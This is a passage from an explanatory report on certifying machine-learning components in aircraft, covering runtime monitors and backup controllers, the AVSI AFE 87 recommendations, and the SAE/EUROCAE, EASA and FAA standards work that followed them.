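A sensor that first detects the obstacle at 1,500 meters leaves 7.5 seconds, which is too little time for the maneuver however fast the electronics are. A backup that acts earlier has more room, but it also takes over more often when there is no real danger.

Computing time is unlikely to be the main constraint for small networks. Christensen and colleagues measured average times of 20 to 57 millionths of a second per input on a workstation, while ACAS X updates its advice about once a second. In the example, waiting for the next update could take up another 200 meters.

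A fixed distance is a crude trigger, because the room an aircraft needs depends on its speed and direction. Singletary and colleagues instead have a computer repeatedly predict what would happen if the backup took over now. In simplified notation, they calculate a safety margin

m(x) = min{ h(x₀), …, h(x_T), b(x_T) }

where x is the aircraft's current state and x₀ to x_T are its predicted states over the next T seconds under the backup. The function h is positive inside all the limits and negative outside them. The function b is positive or zero if the aircraft has reached a condition that the backup can maintain indefinitely. If m(x) is positive, the backup can still save the aircraft. As the margin shrinks, the system blends more of the backup's commands into the pilot's, so there is no sudden switch.

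The team tested this in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a pilot deliberately tried to exceed altitude and acceleration limits and to leave the permitted airspace. The system kept the aircraft within its altitude and airspace limits, but acceleration exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the simplified model assumed.

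This is good evidence that automatic intervention can work on a real, fast aircraft. But the system was supervising a human, and the mathematical guarantee holds only to the extent that the model matches the aircraft. The limits were also easy to define, because an airspace boundary is a line on a map that no camera has to recognize.

The flights are also relevant to AVSI's warning about several monitors acting at once. One monitor might command a climb to avoid terrain while another commands a descent to avoid traffic. Singletary and colleagues combine all the limits in a single margin with one backup maneuver. When the aircraft approached the airspace boundary and the altitude floor at the same time, the system banked it to about 60 degrees while pulling up. Separate monitors from different suppliers would still need an analysis of how their commands interact.

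A monitor that can intervene quickly is still no help if its information is wrong. For example, if it shares a faulty altimeter with the learned component, both may treat a dangerously low aircraft as safe. AVSI therefore wants the monitor and backup to be suitably independent of the learned component, including in their sensors, power and computers, and to tolerate some sensor failures.

### When no conventional backup exists

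AVSI concedes that a system-level monitor works well only for functions that ordinary avionics can already perform, yet much of the industry's interest is in functions they can't. AVSI suggests a tightly coupled monitor for these. But if nobody can write a specification or a reference model, the monitor has only earlier recordings for comparison, which can show that current conditions are unfamiliar but not that the network's answer is wrong.

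Recent research on camera-based landing has made such monitors more practical. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) groups monitors by whether they check the aircraft's operating conditions against those intended, the input's resemblance to the training data, or the network's internal states and outputs for abnormalities. The paper tests this scheme on runway detection and recommends combining the three types.

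Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) write that checking the input is essential for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. Their report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, is a joint study by EASA and the company Daedalean.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a monitor that checks inside the network for features relevant to the task. If it finds too few, the system can discard the network's answer. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a check from satellite navigation, in which a receiver uses surplus measurements to find any that disagree with the rest. Here the measurements are points on the runway that the network has located in the image. The check can reject a point that does not fit the others, but it could miss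 an error that shifted all the points consistently.

All these monitors help to detect trouble, but they don't solve the problem of how to steer the aircraft afterward. A pilot who loses camera guidance on approach can often climb away and try again. Paul and colleagues study a hypothetical system that keeps the aircraft aligned with the runway after touchdown, when this is not an option. The system has three cameras, each feeding its own network through a filter that removes abnormal images.

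As with any replicated software, the three channels could share a weakness. The network trained on all four lighting conditions had an error four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions. If all three channels used that network, they would all become less accurate at night. *GURU* notes that the nuclear industry's established way to protect digital controls against such shared faults is to use different designs, but AVSI's doubts about whether separately trained networks are independent apply here too.

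The monitors also cannot safely switch off all three channels, because Paul and colleagues classify the loss of steering data from every channel as catastrophic, just like dangerously wrong data.

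## How regulators, standards bodies and researchers used the findings

Neither the FAA nor EASA has an established way to approve a learned component for a job as critical as keeping an aircraft on the runway. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept no learned component at assurance levels A or B, and the FAA wants to start with low-risk functions such as advice to pilots. This caution is consistent with AVSI's findings, but it is harder to tell how much the report influenced it, because many of the same organizations worked on the report, the standards that followed and the first applications.

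### From the project to the standards committee

In 2019, the year before AVSI published the AFE 87 report, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE created a joint committee on AI, called G-34 at SAE and WG-114 at EUROCAE. AVSI says that members of AFE 87's management committee had promoted creating these groups and intended to bring them their recommendations.

The two efforts still share people. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists David Redman of AVSI, one of three authors listed for the release version of the AFE 87 report, as document editor. The group's chairs come from Airbus and Thales, which both took part in AFE 87. Its secretary, Radoslaw Zakrzewski, is probably the Radek Zakrzewski who contributed to AFE 87 for Collins, since Radek is a short form of Radoslaw. This overlap is the best evidence that AFE 87 influenced later standards, but it does not show which ideas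 the members brought with them.

The committee began with a survey of gaps, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, better known by its subtitle, *Statement of Concerns*. It examines whether existing standards suit machine learning and what a new standard would need. SAE issued it as AIR6988 on April 30, 2021, and EUROCAE dates its own edition, ER-022, to the end of 2020.

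Bezzecchi and colleagues list six concerns from it. Five closely match AVSI's concerns about existing assurance methods, traceability, training data, unintended behavior and explainability. The sixth is that a component with probabilistic performance brings uncertainty into the conventional systems around it. AVSI raised part of this when it noted that safety assessments do not assign failure probabilities to software. The committee's scope was wider than AVSI's, including ground systems such as those for air traffic management.

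Two groups that compare machine learning with the same standards should find much the same gaps, so the resemblance does not prove borrowing. Similarities in later American research do not prove it either. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) wrote the NASA memorandum *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* to inform the FAA. Like AVSI, they concentrate on frozen networks and want evidence of generalization, robustness and representative data. They leave open how much evidence would be enough at each level of criticality, a question that AVSI could not answer either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an FAA project that ran from 2021 to 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. AVSI had also called for new standards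 six years earlier.

Bezzecchi and colleagues cite AFE 87 directly in their paper for the European Rotorcraft Forum. They write that the FAA and EASA "have endorsed the concerns" of both the committee and AFE 87, but they cite no document in which either regulator did so. Fabre works for Airbus Helicopters and Cofer for Collins, and Airbus and Collins were both members of AFE 87. The FAA was also a member, so it would partly be endorsing its own work. EASA's endorsement would count for more because EASA was not a member. It published its first AI roadmap in 2020, the same year as AVSI's report, so it had probably identified similar problems on its own. Even if both regulators endorsed the concerns, they did not necessarily accept AVSI's remedies.

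### What two level D cases show

Some engineers have argued that industry does not need to wait for new standards. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, went through DO-178C objective by objective and concluded that a learned component can meet everything the standard requires at level D. They cite the *Statement of Concerns*, not AFE 87, for the gaps in existing standards.

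The argument depends on where training fits into development. System engineers train the network and hand the finished model to the software team, which treats it as the low-level requirements, the detailed instructions from which programmers write code. This is reasonable because a trained network is a list of simple arithmetic operations that a programmer can turn directly into code. The high-level requirements remain in ordinary text and state what the network should do and how well.

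At level D, developers must write and check those high-level requirements. They must also test the finished program against them, in normal and abnormal conditions and on the target computer, and show that the tests cover every requirement. They need not trace or verify the low-level requirements, or measure structural coverage. Nobody can do these last tasks meaningfully for a neural network, so level D avoids the main obstacles.

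The way developers store the weights also matters. If they keep the weights in a separate data file, as they do with configuration tables, DO-178C requires them to verify all the behavior that results from the file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network, so they rule the option out. Because the network behaves identically wherever the weights are stored, the result depends on how the standard classifies them and does not reflect any added knowledge of the network.

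The argument fails at level C because the objectives for low-level requirements, which don't apply at level D, apply there. Dmitriev and colleagues leave the higher levels to future work. Even at level D, doubts about the data can remain, as they did for the battery monitor that Daw and Holloway describe.

Collins has taken a level D component, its Recommended Cruise Level function, further in practice. The function suggests altitudes to pilots, using a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

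Collins sent the FAA a white paper covering the network's design, intended operating conditions, training data, training procedure and test results. The two then went through the FAA's issue-paper process, which settles how an applicant can show compliance when a design raises new questions. They agreed on a means of compliance that applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for equipment. The FAA did not relax its demands on the network even though it was only one part of a larger piece of software.

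This is a narrow precedent. An agreed means of compliance sets out what evidence an applicant has to produce, but agreeing on it does not mean the product is approved. The account also comes from a paper that a Collins engineer helped write. And the function is an easy case, because engineers can check the network against the older algorithm and a pilot can reject a bad suggestion.

Neither case resolves AVSI's concern about levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or nearly so. At those levels, developers must meet all the objectives that Dmitriev and colleagues avoid, and people independent of the developers must carry out some of the checks.

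The FAA hopes to extend approval step by step as experience with low-risk applications builds confidence. Regulators can learn from that experience which kinds of evidence are useful, but it cannot by itself justify a level A approval. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each used the altitude adviser for 3,000 hours in a year without a failure. With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate would be below 3/3,000,000, or one per million hours. Showing a rate below one per billion hours would take 1,000 such years, and the results would still be weak evidence about a different network doing a different job.

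### The four requests for standards

AVSI asked standards bodies to set objectives for curating training data, training the model, arguing for its safety in an assurance case, and using simulation. An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use.

The joint committee's draft standard (SAE ARP6983, EUROCAE ED-324) covers the first two requests most fully. Its basic unit is the "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more trained models together with the data processing needed to run them. Development follows two Vs joined into a W. In the first V, developers write requirements for the constituent, prepare the data, then train and verify the model. In the second, they build the model into software or hardware and verify it again as part of the system. DO-178C still applies to the code, and DO-254 to the electronics.

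One process in the draft covers how data is collected, prepared and divided into training, validation and test sets, as well as its quality. Another covers building and training the model. Developers must also show that the model performs as well on the aircraft's computers as it did in training. AVSI's separate verification set had the same purpose.

The committee considered two guides that rely on safety cases, AMLAS from the University of York and UL 4600 for autonomous vehicles, but it has not organized its draft around an assurance case. The draft that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe is a set of processes much like those in DO-178C. SAE International and EUROCAE told the FAA in August 2025 that it "does not disturb the existing eco-system of standards". Manufacturers will find this approach familiar, but an applicant who completes every process must still trust that the processes are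 enough.

Bezzecchi and colleagues list no process that deals specifically with simulation, which was AVSI's fourth request. The omission will matter more when the committee takes up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, often in a simulator. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue of the standard.

EASA's answer to AVSI's requests is learning assurance, a version of development assurance for components that learn from data. Applicants take planned steps to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component performs, generalizes and tolerates disturbances well enough. The draft standard uses the same concept. EASA's guidance is more specific than AVSI's criteria. Applicants must define what counts as complete, accurate and correctly labeled data for their application, then verify the data against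 those definitions. Another objective, LM-04, calls for numerical generalization bounds.

A generalization bound limits how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on the examples used to build it. In a simple textbook version, a developer picks one of N possible models using n randomly drawn examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ error on the examples + √( ln(N/δ) / 2n )

A network with 1,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, is one of at most 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible models. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.105, so a network that made no mistakes on its examples could still be wrong on up to 10.5 percent of new inputs. With a million weights, the term is greater than 3, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

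Researchers have tighter bounds, and a separate test set usually gives a much better figure, but both normally depend on representative examples. EASA has looked for practical ways to meet learning assurance objectives. Its *Artificial Intelligence* notice describes MLEAP, a two-year research project in which Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis tried to identify concrete means of compliance.

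The FAA is concerned that the draft standard puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on the model they deploy. FAA staff had contributed to AFE 87, whose own requests were largely about process. The FAA now expects applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of each system and show that the deployed version meets them:

- Precision: how closely the model's output agrees with the output specified in the data.
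- Behavior: what the model does inside its intended operating conditions and outside them.
- Expected error: a statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions.
- Level of confidence: a statistical assessment of how good the model's output is.
- Sensitivity: how much the output changes when the input changes.
- Data completeness: whether the data cover the range of valid inputs.

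The FAA has good reason to examine the finished model, since a careful process can still produce a bad network. The list also suits a function like the altitude adviser, if its inputs are a few numbers whose ranges engineers can cover with data. It is much harder to apply to a camera system, because nobody can define the full range of valid images. At level A, the statistical measures are subject to the limits of testing that Butler and Finelli calculated. A process standard does not solve this problem, because nobody has shown that following a particular training process makes dangerous errors rare enough.

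### The delayed standard and the European rules

The draft standard stops at level C, and the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The first issue also covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. Regulators take part in the committee, so the limit reflects their caution as well as industry's.

Even this restricted standard is late. SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more comments between August and mid-September. The committee then planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, listed ED-324 as under development. In late October, EUROCAE's page for the group still listed it as a draft, with a target date of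 December 31, 2026.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried the standard would come too late to support its own rules on AI, which the EU's AI Act requires. Those rules are also unfinished. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. In September it had not yet responded to them. The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and a second proposal will apply them to particular areas of aviation.

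In June 2026 EASA released a draft concept paper that would extend its guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and symbols. The draft also covers Level 3, which EASA calls advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. EASA's Levels 1 to 3 describe how people and AI share the work, and are separate from assurance levels A to E. A system that needs little human involvement could still be a level D component if its failure would do little harm.

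### The unfinished follow-on project

AVSI planned to test its recommendations on two worked examples, one network that outputs a number and one that sorts inputs into classes. It also wanted university researchers to help define a "golden" dataset. The plan for the follow-on project, AFE 89, reduced the two examples to one.

In July 2026, almost five years after AFE 89 was due to end, AVSI still listed the project's cost as "TBD" and was inviting participants. AVSI's program page, *Artificial Intelligence in Aerospace Systems*, lists only AFE 87 and AFE 89. AVSI therefore appears never to have started the trial that was supposed to validate its recommendations.

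The joint committee may provide worked examples instead. It is preparing use cases that show how to apply the draft standard. In August 2025 it planned to publish them by mid-2026, but EUROCAE now gives a target of June 30, 2027, seven years after AVSI proposed its own examples.
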